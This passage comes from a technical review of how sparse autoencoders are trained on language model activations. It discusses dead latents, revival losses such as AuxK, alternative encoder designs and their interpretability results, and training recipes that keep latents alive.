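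Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such borderline latents in their artificial data. When they allowed few active latents per input, many latents fired so rarely that they counted as dead despite AuxK, though a looser definition would have called them alive. Even the rarest true features in the data occurred about once in 2,000 inputs, far more often than these latents fired, so the latents could not have been tracking any of them properly. The researchers suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

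Their results for Matching Pursuit autoencoders are a clearer counterexample. This design picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches what the earlier ones left unexplained. It had no dead latents in any setting and reconstructed the data better than any other design, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, reconstruction improved further while the match with the true features got worse. The autoencoder was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. An autoencoder can therefore have no dead latents and low reconstruction error without having found the right features. Because this design used no revival loss, the result doesn't show that AuxK produces false features.

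The same study gives good evidence for revival. Matryoshka autoencoders must reconstruct each input several times, using only the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on. They matched the true features best overall but had many dead latents when few latents could be active. Ordinary AuxK trains all dead latents on the residual of the full autoencoder, which is a poor training target for latents in the first group. Giving each group its own residual reduced the number of dead latents and improved the match with the true features, even though the revival loss does not act on that match directly. The gains were largest where dead latents had been common.

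Results on real language models show that active latents can differ greatly in quality. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B, all with AuxK. A standard encoder scores a latent by an inner product, which grows with both the activation vector's length and its alignment with the latent. The paper's cosine encoders depend mainly on direction and learn how much weight to give length, using either one setting for all latents or one per latent.

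| Encoder | Dead latents | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.7% | 20.1% |
| Cosine, shared setting | 0.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 21.3% |
| Cosine, separate settings | 0.0% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 19.2% |

The fourth column shows how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, as measured by SAEBench and averaged over eight datasets. The cosine encoders scored about 14 points higher, although the dead-latent count and the overall variance explained would not have shown any difference.

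Many of the standard encoder's extra latents seem to track the length of the vector. Those with no close counterpart in the cosine autoencoder fired 22 times as much on the longest quarter of vectors as on the shortest. Length has little effect on the language model's predictions, because the model normalises each vector before passing it to the next layer. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of two tokens' vectors, the predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. These latents were therefore active but represented something the model barely uses. The standard autoencoder also reconstructed long vectors poorly. On the longest quarter, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals.

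With every encoder, only about a fifth of the latents counted as interpretable. A language model described each sampled latent from the passages on which it fired most strongly, and another checked whether the description predicted where else the latent would fire. The exact share depends on how strict this test is, but the result doesn't support treating every live latent as a readable concept.

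The number of dead latents can also vary widely for the same kind of encoder. In a separate test of dictionary size, Naihin and Stambler found that 77.4 per cent of the standard encoder's latents were dead, rising to 89.4 per cent when they tripled the number of latents. The zeros in the table evidently depend on training conditions as well as the encoder.

An autoencoder with many dead latents can still have useful live ones. The Google DeepMind team worked with an autoencoder for GPT-2 XL in which most of the 131,072 latents were dead. One live latent responded to anger, and adding its decoder vector to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively than an established method did.

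All these scores describe whole autoencoders or samples of their latents, so they don't show whether revived latents are as good as those that never died. A direct test would record which latents the revival loss brought back and compare them with latents that never died and fire about as often. The comparison should cover how interpretable the latents are, whether they reappear when training starts from a different random seed, and whether the language model uses them.

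Stability across seeds would not be enough to show that a latent is a real feature, because a side effect of training can be just as reproducible. Anthropic's February update discusses latents that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. In a replication by Neel Nanda, the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, which was the same for every seed, while their decoder vectors looked random. Anthropic traced the shared encoder direction to the way training pushes down the activations of latents that do not represent anything useful.

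Tests of what the language model uses would be more informative. In April 2024, Anthropic set individual latents to zero or doubled them, and compared how much this harmed the model's predictions with the effect of other changes of the same size. Preliminary results suggested that the latents' directions affect the model more than would be expected by chance. Running the same test on revived latents alone would show whether this is true of them too.

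### Keeping latents alive from the start

Developers can also reduce the need for a revival loss by preventing latents from dying. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left fewer than 1 per cent of latents dead, without resampling or ghost grads. It initialised each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder vector. It also raised the L1 coefficient from zero over the first 5 per cent of training, so that latents had time to learn useful directions before the penalty took full effect. Finally, it let the decoder vectors vary in length and included their length in the penalty, which Anthropic believed was the most important change from its original method. The recipe worked for autoencoders with several million latents.

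Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that dead latents were not a problem in L1 autoencoders when they raised the L1 coefficient gradually. But these autoencoders recovered the true features poorly in a version of the data with deeper hierarchies, so neither preventing latents from dying nor reviving them guarantees good features. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in its recipe, which it had designed to lower the training loss without addressing the fact that a low loss was not its ultimate goal.

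The evidence for changing the optimiser is weaker. Adam, the usual optimiser, updates each weight using a running average of recent gradients. The Google DeepMind team switched off this averaging, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Anthropic recommended changing the setting that controls the averaging in February 2024, but used the standard value of 0.9 in April. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that dead latents became less common when they lowered the learning rate towards the end of training.

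Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) brought back two ideas it had dropped a year earlier. The January 2025 recipe has a tanh sparsity penalty, now combined with a learned threshold below which a latent does not fire. It also has a new auxiliary term, the pre-act loss, which penalises latents for staying below their thresholds. The coefficient of this loss is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, but a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is penalised on the other 99,999.

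This recipe therefore has separate terms that penalise latents for firing and for not firing. Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, and considers it important to set the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training. It had not tested every part of the recipe separately, and its update does not compare the quality of the latents with and without the pre-act loss.
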